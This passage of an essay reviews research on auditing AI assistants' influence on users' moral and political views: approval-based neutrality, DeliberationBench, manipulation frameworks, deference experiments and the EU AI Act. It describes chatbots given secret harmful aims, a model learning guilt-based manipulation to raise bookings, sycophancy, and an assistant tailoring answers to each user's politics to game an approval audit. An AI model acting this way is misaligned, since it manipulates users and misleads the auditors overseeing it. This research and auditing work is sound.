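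The winner depends on which answers the auditor tries, since a fourth answer rated 0.70 and 0.69 would beat B. The formula also doesn't limit how much approval can be lost for the sake of equality. If the only candidates were rated (0.70, 0.30) and (0.32, 0.31), it would choose the second, lowering one side's approval by 0.38 to raise the other's by 0.01. Stray and colleagues expect that endless small changes of wording would always yield an answer on the frontier with exactly equal approval. But both sides might rate that answer low, so the auditor has to measure how much approval is lost by choosing it.

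### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy issues that depend largely on values, including abortion, the death penalty and gun control. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted towards either side. Five models answered each question with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

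The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, has 208,152 ratings. A score of 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree", and 1 means "strongly agree". The last column below shows the number of issues, out of 20, on which each kind of answer had maximum equal approval among the eight.

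| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

On average, each side scored the balanced answer only 0.06 (about 8 per cent) lower than an answer that argued that side's case. On the statement "This AI response is fair", the difference was 2 per cent or less.

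Liberals liked the default answers of every model except Grok more than conservatives did, and the gap was widest for GPT. Conservatives rated the balanced answer almost as highly as liberals did, so a general distrust of AI is unlikely to explain these gaps.

Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, and these leans largely cancelled out in the average. Its answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. For the rest, some other answer was better for one side and at least as good for the other.

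The balanced answer's approval scores of 0.68 and 0.69 are fairly modest, falling between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". The loss of approval from balance also varied a lot, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Some participants rejected balance altogether. One wrote, after reading a balanced answer about public funding for private schooling, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

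### Flattery, small groups and truth

One worry about using approval as a standard is that people approve of whatever agrees with them. Agreement does help, since each side scored its own case about 0.27 higher than its opponents' case. Stray and colleagues reply that both sides judge the same answer, so an answer that flatters one side loses approval from the other. They also had a model classify participants' written comments. Participants cited agreement with their own view as a reason for liking 36 per cent of the one-sided answers they liked, but only 10 per cent of the balanced ones.

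The reply works only if both sides see the same answer. Suppose an assistant guesses each user's politics and argues for that user's side. By the figures above, conservatives would rate its answers 0.74 and liberals 0.75. That is more approval than the balanced answer got, and the two sides' ratings are just as close. An auditor who surveyed users about their own conversations would therefore give this assistant the top score. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to show each answer to people on the other side as well.

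Small groups present a different problem, because somebody must decide which sides count. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups. Stray and colleagues suggest a method of finding them that guarantees representation to every like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. Five sides would therefore guarantee representation only to groups of 20 per cent or more, and a religious minority of 4 per cent would need 25 sides to be guaranteed it.

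Once a group is included, its approval counts as much as a majority's, which Stray and colleagues see as a protection for minorities. But the method includes a position only if it has enough followers, regardless of how plausible it is. In a society where few people opposed slavery, the method could have left out the abolitionists.

Another criticism is that treating unequal sides equally helps keep them unequal. Stray and colleagues answer that equal approval favours the smaller side, which is often the less powerful one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They see neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides, and add that openly favouring one would drive the other to a different source of information. They accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

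An answer can also win approval without being true. Stray and colleagues hope that each side will punish misleading arguments from the other, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future research. The mechanism seems weakest where both sides share a mistake, because neither has a reason to object.

### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

A high approval score doesn't show how an answer affected its readers' opinions. A second standard is based on those opinions and uses the deliberative poll as its model of good influence. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey to measure how opinions have changed.

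*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking with an AI changes political opinions in a similar way to taking part in a deliberative poll. It used results from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, climate, voting and chatbots. More than half were about chatbots, for example whether they should be as humanlike as possible.

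The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest served as a control group and talked with the model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade, and they suggested that participants open by asking for help in exploring their own views.

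For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. The association was significant for the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and the questions on chatbots (p = 0.01). In the control group, it was not significant for either set of questions (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

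Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The control group was also only a third as large, which makes an association harder to detect there.

An association of this kind mainly reflects the pattern of the changes and little of their size. Suppose polls had moved opinion on three proposals by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6 points. A model that moved opinion by +3.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points would have effects that correlate perfectly with those of the polls, despite being three times as large. An auditor would therefore also need to report the size of the changes.

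The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions. One topic, targets for greenhouse gas emissions, showed a difference (p = 0.01), but it was not significant after correction for testing 12 topics. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. By Lakens's formula, groups of that size are large enough to reliably rule out only differences larger than about 0.6 standard deviations.

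Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, which included accuracy and how compelling its responses were. If the models' influence really was similar, users' opinions of a conversation are a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

### Why the spread of opinion matters

The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the original polls, but after the conversations it rose by 0.11 on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was significant compared with the same people's earlier ratings but not compared with the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that discussing the topics with an AI made people's opinions more spread out.

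The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, may explain why the models didn't narrow the gap as the polls had, but they did not test this.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in spread was due to deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls whose control groups answered the surveys but did not join the discussions. One was the 2023 forum that supplied the chatbot questions for DeliberationBench, though the paper used data from all four countries involved. On the typical question, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3 per cent among those who deliberated and by 5.8 per cent among those who only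 answered the survey twice.

The other poll, held in 32 countries in 2022, concerned safety and governance in virtual worlds. Deliberation increased the variance on 28 of 71 questions and reduced it on the other 43, while in the control group the variance rose on only two. Whether deliberation widens or narrows the spread of opinion depends on the issue, so a wider spread does not show that a model's influence was unlike deliberation.

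Goyal and colleagues also measured how far people change places, which the spread can't reveal. They used a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in reverse order

If nobody changes places, τ is 1. In the 32-country poll, it was typically 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, which means that about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65 per cent without it. The difference is small but appeared on 69 of the 71 questions. An auditor could use the same statistic to detect an assistant that reverses many people's moral positions without changing the average or the spread.

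### Whether deliberation deserves to be the standard

DeliberationBench assumes that deliberative polls change opinions mainly through good influences, such as information, reflection and discussion. The evidence for this is mixed. In a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved towards a proposal when more of the statements in the discussion supported it. The link was stronger when speakers gave more justification for their statements, but not when they offered more new ideas.

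That may not be evidence of reasoned persuasion. A statement's justification score depended on whether it contained examples or anecdotes, so a touching but misleading story could score as well as a sound argument. The study was also observational, so people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then said so in the discussion.

Deliberation may also favour some values over others. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, examined 65 survey statements on which earlier deliberative polls had significantly changed opinion. (These are not the 65 proposals in DeliberationBench.) Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. The researchers suggest this may be because a process that treats everyone as equals and looks for the common good brings those ideas to mind when participants answer the second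 survey.

The sample included only statements on which opinion had changed, so it can't show how often deliberation has this effect. It also can't show whether the effect came from the process or from the facts people learned. But if the pattern is general, deliberative polls may have neutrality of treatment, because they give each side a comparable hearing, without neutrality of effects. A model that matched their results would then have the same lean.

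Hewitt and colleagues accept that no process is free of bias, since experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials. They also acknowledge that deliberative polling has its roots in Western liberal democracy and that Confucian or communitarian traditions may not share its idea of desirable influence. They propose using polls and participants from other countries. This would show whether people elsewhere change their minds in the same way, but it would not satisfy someone who rejects the procedure itself, such as a believer who thinks scripture or the elders should settle moral questions.

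Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out many proposals for this reason, including those on immigration, and they expect some of the rest to need new data soon. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay on the benchmark, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call for a continual supply of new polls, which they think is feasible with enough funding. They also plan to test new models cheaply with simulated users and run experiments on people only when a simulation gives an unusual result.

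Finally, a model might inform people better than a poll does. If the briefing materials left out an important fact and the model supplied it, users could rightly move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants. Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should investigate such differences case by case and that developers should not train models to match the polls. This is sensible, but it means a low score can only prompt an investigation. The investigators would then need another standard to decide whether the model or the poll had the better influence.

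Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a high score can also be misleading, because a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model spreads true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

### Approval, movement and inertness

Maximum equal approval and DeliberationBench can give different results for the same system, and both can differ from the result of a test for moral inertness. Suppose that deliberative polls had shifted opinion on a set of questions about punishment. The table shows how four hypothetical assistants would do under each standard. The baseline for inertness is having no conversation.

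| Assistant | Equal approval | Match with polls | Inertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss punishment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gives both sides and changes nobody's mind | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives both sides and shifts opinion as the polls did | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Argues one side and shifts opinion as the polls did | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The refusal fails the approval standard if both sides would prefer a good answer, such as answer C in the earlier example, to no answer. Apart from that case, approval depends on the text of the answer, and an answer can be approved however much influence it has. Stray acknowledges that an answer with maximum equal approval may be very persuasive.

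Under DeliberationBench, by contrast, people are expected to change their minds. An inert assistant would produce no pattern of change to compare with the polls, much like the travel conversations in the control group. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat zero correlation as a cause for concern, so for them inertness is a warning sign.

Both groups of researchers reject the idea that a model should have no effect on users' views. Stray describes a 2024 experiment in which talking about politics with several models made Americans more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. He argues that this shift does not in itself show bias, because people may have heard good arguments. He warns that a model trained to have no effect on people's votes might hide important facts or even lie to stop users from changing their minds.

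This is a strong objection to using "no change" as a training target, but its force depends on the baseline. Suppose a web search would move people five points against the death penalty because they would learn about wrongful convictions. An assistant that hid those cases and left its users' views unchanged would have no influence compared with no conversation. Compared with a web search, it would have an influence of five points in favour of the death penalty and could fail the audit. A baseline that includes easily available facts therefore removes much of the incentive to hide them, but not the incentive to withhold a good argument that a search would not turn up.

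### Moral questions and several cultures

Researchers would have to replace most of the questions to apply either standard to moral influence. Even on plainly moral issues, PARETO's questions are about policy. Its abortion question is about whether abortion should be legal, and someone who thinks abortion is wrong may still want it to be legal. She would count as liberal on the policy question, although she agrees with many conservatives on the moral one.

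People may also share a moral verdict for different reasons. A Catholic and a Confucian might both think it wrong to put a parent in a care home, the Catholic because of a commandment and the Confucian because of what a son or daughter should be. If an answer explained only the Catholic's reasons, the Confucian could fairly say that it left out his view. An auditor who sorted people by verdict alone would put the two on the same side and might not notice the omission. The auditor could also sort people by tradition, but this quickly produces more groups than the three to five that Stray thinks practical.

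The format of the balanced answers could also cause problems. Stray and colleagues instructed the model to end each one with a summary of the trade-offs. People who regard abortion as killing may not accept that there is a trade-off to summarise, which might be one reason balanced answers lost so much approval among conservatives on that issue. Of the participants who strongly disliked an answer, 6 or 7 per cent complained that it treated an ethical question as a matter of costs and benefits. That share could well be higher if all the questions were moral.

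Comparing approval across cultures poses a problem similar to comparing value between moral theories. People in some countries readily choose "strongly agree" on surveys, while people in others tend to avoid the ends of the scale. If Brazilians rated an answer 0.80 and Japanese participants rated it 0.65, the two groups might like it equally but use the scale differently. Auditors could estimate this difference by asking both groups to rate the same uncontroversial answers, but they would have to assume that both groups like those answers equally.

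DeliberationBench would need new polls on moral questions, and these would be harder to organise than polls on taxes. Economists who disagree about a wealth tax can form a panel of experts, but it is less clear who the experts on filial duty are. A panel of philosophers would give different answers from a panel of clergy or of people who have cared for a dying parent. Deliberation may also change moral opinions less. Gastil and colleagues found the strongest shifts in values on statements of fact, not on statements about what ought to happen. If deliberation barely changes people's basic moral judgements, most of the variation in the poll results will be noise, and no model could match it well.

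The 32-country poll shows that deliberation is possible on this scale and in 19 languages. But deliberation might move opinion in opposite directions in different countries. If it made Danes more accepting of care homes and Koreans less so, a model could match both polls only by influencing users differently in each country. A benchmark that averaged the two polls might show no change, and the assistant that matched it best would then be one that changed no one's opinion in either country.

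## Persuasion by reasons, deference and manipulation

A model can match the results of a deliberative poll by misleading people in the right direction, so another proposal is to judge a system by how it changes minds, not by how much or in which direction. On this view, the woman's more lenient attitude to care homes is not a problem if the assistant gave her accurate information and relevant reasons and she weighed them herself. Scaring her with a misleading story would count against the assistant even if her view had barely moved.

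The proposal suits useful advisers, since they can hardly avoid changing some minds. It also seems to spare the auditor from deciding whether leniency about care homes is an improvement. But it doesn't guarantee neutral effects. An assistant could offer sound arguments on every question, and so pass a test of process, yet still move most of its users towards utilitarianism.

### Three ways to change a mind

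*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion by AI as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output instead exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is one kind of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt may manipulate them without giving them any false beliefs.

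Deference means adopting a judgement because a source gave it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai illustrate it with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja it is raining, or point at the window so she sees for herself. She reaches the same belief either way, but if he only tells her, the belief depends on his reliability. Deference can be partial, as when someone follows a friend's advice both for the friend's reasons and because the friend is usually right.

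El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion and manipulation as properties of a message, whereas deference is something the listener does. A message can therefore meet their definition of rational persuasion and still persuade because the listener defers.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the assistant tells the woman about a real care-home resident who died after staff ignored her for two days. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a similar example, in which someone stops you from flying by telling you about real recent crashes. But they also note that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, even though they tell smokers nothing new. The difference may be that the fear is in proportion to the risk of smoking but far exceeds the risk of flying. If so, an auditor would need to know how common such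 neglect is, and could test whether the story still sways people who have been told how common it is.

Now suppose the assistant explains why a promise to a parent might lapse when keeping it would ruin two lives. The woman skims the explanation, thinks it sounds sensible and adopts the conclusion. She has deferred to the assistant, even though the argument may be excellent and nobody has manipulated her.

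Leading questions are even harder to judge. "How will you feel if he dies there alone?" contains no claim, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it. It steers her by choosing what she thinks about next, but so does "What does he say he wants?" Every question does this, so steering alone can't make a question manipulative. It matters more whether the assistant also raises considerations on the other side, and whether she can tell what conclusion the questions are leading her toward. An auditor could check the balance by comparing the questions the assistant asks users who start with opposite views.

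### Four marks of manipulation by AI

Carroll and colleagues study systems that manipulate people without their designers meaning them to. They characterise such manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each. For example, if a chain of care homes trained a chatbot to maximise bookings, the chatbot could learn to manipulate people even though the chain never meant it to.

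The chatbot has an **incentive** to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a causal diagram in which the chatbot's words affect the daughter's guilt, her guilt affects whether she books, and bookings determine the reward. Because her guilt lies on the path from words to reward, the chatbot has an incentive to influence it. However, the chatbot may never learn to act on that incentive. A model without the incentive may still manipulate people by imitating the manipulative people in its training text.

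Under the deliberately minimal definition of **intent** used here, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A single remark that happened to make the daughter feel guilty would not qualify. If the chatbot switched to flattery when guilt stopped producing bookings, that would look more like planning. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

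**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and assents to it is persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent is coerced. The second claim seems too broad, because the daughter may know that the chatbot is working on her guilt, resent it and give in anyway, although she was free to close the window. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure by asking users, who may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

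**Harm** causes the most trouble for a neutrality audit. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this, an auditor needs a baseline and a view of what makes a daughter better off, and that view depends on the disputed question of filial duty. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but that would count a program that teaches mathematics as manipulating its pupils. An auditor who wants to avoid moral judgements therefore has a reason to assess incentives, intent and covertness but not harm.

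### The mechanism-based approach

El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar choice by separating process harm from outcome harm. On their account, manipulation always harms the process by which someone decides, whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion does not harm that process, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone gives a parent good reasons to serve a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend focusing on process, partly because people agree more widely that manipulation is harmful than that particular outcomes are.

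They then divide persuasion by AI into six mechanisms, each with features that an auditor can look for in a model's output or design:

| Mechanism | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating emotions |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, misrepresented identity |
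| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, pressure to conform |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, cherry-picked facts |

Some mechanisms are more suspect than others. Personalisation involves little process harm in itself, since good advice to someone with a history of burnout should take that history into account. But it can make other tactics more effective, for example by identifying users who are anxious enough for fearmongering to work. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

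Akbulut and colleagues took eight manipulative cues from this work, including appeals to fear and guilt, and used another model to count them in conversations about public policy. The tested model used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Both versions shifted beliefs about policy more than the information cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.

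Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one country holds in another.

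Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied hidden aims in everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o about subjects such as money, privacy and relationships. Some versions of the model had a secret harmful aim, such as encouraging spending or emotional dependence. Others had a secret prosocial aim, such as encouraging rest, and the control group's version had no secret aim. Participants rated relevant beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

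The model moved beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction when its aims were harmful, whether or not it personalised its advice, but had no significant effect when its aims were prosocial. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already held the prosocial beliefs, which left little room for movement. The difference therefore doesn't show that harmful aims make a model more persuasive. The researchers also determine whether influence is manipulative before judging whether it is wrong, so their scheme can recognise manipulation for a good cause.

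*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts this design to test whether telling users about manipulative tactics during a conversation changes the tactics' effect on their beliefs, which makes it a useful experiment on covertness. But these studies mostly concern practical and political beliefs, and none separates people who weighed the model's reasons from people who deferred to it.

### Whether good reasons do the persuading

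Landes, Francis and Everett tried to make that separation for moral judgements. Their three experiments, all in Britain, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one of these conflicts, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then a stranger online offers $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

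In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI. There was no group without advice, so the 13 points measure only the difference between the two kinds of advice.

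The second experiment tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice on the dilemma. During the tryout, half of them used a helpful version of the assistant and the rest used one that the researchers had instructed to be useless. The useless version told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version.

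Yet the useless assistant's final advice was just as persuasive. Selfish and altruistic advice differed in effect by about 24 points when it came from the helpful assistant and 29 when it came from the useless one. The difference between the assistants was not significant, but its 90 per cent interval suggests that a bad record weakened the advice by at most three points. This is fairly good evidence that people were not deferring to the assistant because of its reputation.

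Participants might have been persuaded by the assistant's reasons, so the third experiment varied them. All 663 participants received a selfish recommendation from a helpful assistant. One group got good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. The third group got absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when they sell for too little.

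The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does. Landes and colleagues cite a study by Krügel and colleagues, which likewise found that adding a justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

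The evidence for deference is suggestive but not conclusive. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people about 10 points, roughly three more than the bare recommendation did. A rough 90 per cent interval for that difference runs from −0.5 to 6 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or nearly doubled the effect. People given the bare recommendation also saw the main selfish reason, because the restated dilemma mentioned the $300 offer, and some may have reconsidered that reason for themselves. A dilemma in which the best reason is hard to think of would test deference better.

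Even so, the result reveals a weakness in audits that inspect only the quality of a system's arguments. Such an audit would catch the argument about sentient laptops, but it would score the well-argued advice much higher than the bare recommendation, although the two changed people's judgements by similar amounts. It would also attribute the whole 10-point shift to the arguments, when about seven of those points appeared without them.

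Auditors can't rely on users to report why they changed their minds. Participants who received good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, even though their answers had not moved significantly further. An auditor could instead randomly assign people to receive no advice, the recommendation alone, the reasons alone, or both. If removing the reasons barely reduces the advice's effect on people's answers, the system isn't working mainly by rational persuasion, however good its arguments are.

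### Inspiration, authority and moral skill

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that developers should build moral advisers as "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". An authority machine tells the woman what she owes her father. An inspiration machine draws her attention to something, as Rahij does by pointing at the window, and leaves her to judge. They favour Socratic advisers, which mostly ask questions.

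Inspiration has a particular advantage when the adviser is an AI, because it doesn't require the source to be sincere or knowledgeable. In another of their examples, a colleague greets Sonja with a running joke that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She knows he is joking, but when she thinks back over her draft, she sees for herself that she has. Similarly, someone who sees for herself why a promise matters needn't worry whether a language model understands promises.

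Deference is useful too, because it lets people learn things they could never check, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think that deference about morality leaves people without understanding. If the woman only follows instructions, she may act well while the assistant is available but be no wiser without it.

They also worry about moral deskilling, a term associated with the philosopher Shannon Vallor for losing the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. They compare it to the way satellite navigation can weaken people's sense of direction. A driver may not mind that loss, but they consider moral skill valuable in itself, so getting better at something else could not make up for losing it. The comparison makes the worry plausible, but showing that deskilling happens would take a long study of people's moral reasoning without their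 assistants. The advisers they recommend are not a complete remedy either, since a Socratic questioner can ask leading questions, and a user can defer to the answer she thinks is expected.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that influence people harmfully through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It separately bans systems that do so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The article also bans practices that have little to do with persuasion, such as social scoring. A later addition covers AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

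For the ban on manipulation to apply, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, four conditions must hold together:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys one of the listed techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have.
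4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn it from its training data. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, the Commission also treats techniques that people notice but cannot resist as manipulative. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that its severity, duration and reversibility matter. A recital to the Act adds that harm may accumulate over time. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy.

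Changing someone's moral views is therefore not enough to break this law. If a chatbot tricked the woman into believing that care homes are wrong, the condition about behaviour would probably not be met if she did not act on that belief, but it might be if she gave up her job and her health to nurse her father. Article 5 also does not set a standard of neutrality, since a system could promote a single moral outlook to everyone by transparent argument without breaching it.

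The maximum fine for companies is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect in February 2025, but a year later no authority had announced any enforcement action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Whether judging the process is neutral

Judging how a system changes minds can itself involve taking sides on moral questions, which the approach was meant to avoid. The Commission justifies the European ban by appeal to individual autonomy, and both papers by Landes and his colleagues treat deference as a poor way to form moral beliefs. Many people disagree. An Orthodox Jew who asks what he owes his frail mother may want a rabbi to tell him what Jewish law requires. He may believe that the law exists partly to correct his own inclinations, and so see no reason for a Socratic assistant to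 ask what he himself thinks.

The problem extends to the definition of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list pressure to conform among the manipulative strategies. If an assistant tells a Confucian son that his relatives would be ashamed of him, a secular auditor may record this as pressure to conform. The son may consider his family's judgement a relevant reason, perhaps the most relevant one. So people can widely agree that manipulation is wrong and still disagree about which messages are manipulative.

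A defender of the process standard can reply that it need not rank independent reasoning above trust. The auditor could ask whether the user, if she understood how the AI was changing her mind, would accept it by her own standards about what and whom to trust. The Orthodox man, whose standards rest on authority, would accept an accurate report of a rabbinic ruling but not an invented one. The woman with the sick father, whose standards rest on reasons, would accept an argument but not a false claim that the last room will be gone by tonight.

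This reply also explains why a traditional believer might worry about the results of the third experiment. People who trust elders or scripture usually have firm views about who deserves that trust, and few would include a company's chatbot. If their children start adopting its moral recommendations because these seem good enough, the chatbot has become a rival authority, and a bishop could object to that as strongly as a philosopher who values autonomy.

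The reply reduces the moral commitment in the process standard but doesn't remove it. Like Patten's defence of neutrality, it cannot persuade a community whose elders decide for everyone, because it treats each person's own standards as final. Not everyone condemns all deception, either. In the Buddhist Lotus Sutra, a father lures his children out of a burning house by promising them toy carts that aren't there, and according to the text he did nothing wrong. One could answer that the children would approve once they understood, but a developer could say the same about almost any well-meant trick.

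The case against deception is much more widely accepted than the case against deference, so an auditor should treat the two differently. Deception and the exploitation of weaknesses can reasonably count towards a pass or fail. It is better to report how far users defer to the system as a separate figure, without a verdict, because a school that teaches independent thinking and a seminary could reasonably want different levels of deference.

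## Instruments for measuring moral change

An audit of whether an assistant changed people's moral views can detect only the changes its questions measure. In the laptop experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants marked their answers on a line from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Someone who sells to the uncle to honor a deal marks the same point as someone who does it out of affection. If an assistant persuaded the first person to adopt the second person's reasons, her answer on this line would not change.

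Other instruments have blind spots too, and many of these come from the theory of morality behind the instrument.

### Ratings of wrongness

In the simplest instrument, people read a description of an act, such as the care-home statement, and rate how wrong the act is on a scale. People understand it at once, and an auditor can write new cases about whatever a product's users discuss.

Auditors can also use ready-made cases such as the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are short descriptions of bad behaviour, each written to violate one kind of moral rule, such as loyalty or fairness. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 of them to six language models, five times each, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. The models' ratings were most consistent for violations of sanctity and least consistent for loyalty and authority. The study didn't test people, but if they show the same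 pattern, an auditor will need more cases about loyalty than about sanctity to detect a change of the same size.

A scale of wrongness also has a floor. A man who already rates visiting his mother once a month as "not at all wrong" can't give a lower rating if he becomes more lenient. If he comes to admire people who visit theirs weekly, but doesn't think he has a duty to do the same, the scale wouldn't measure that change either.

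### Sacrificial dilemmas and process dissociation

Psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent a greater harm by causing a smaller one. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) describe a typical one in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*. You are driving through a city when a young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car. You can't brake in time, and if you swerve, you will kill or seriously injure an old woman. Is it appropriate to swerve?

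Some researchers ask participants whether an act is appropriate, while Ludwig and colleagues asked whether they would do it. An assistant could change a person's answer to one question without changing their answer to the other, since people sometimes approve of acts they could not bring themselves to do.

The traditional score is the share of sacrifices that a person accepts. People may accept a sacrifice because they care about saving lives or because harming someone doesn't bother them much, so an assistant that made its users more concerned for others could produce the same score as one that made them callous.

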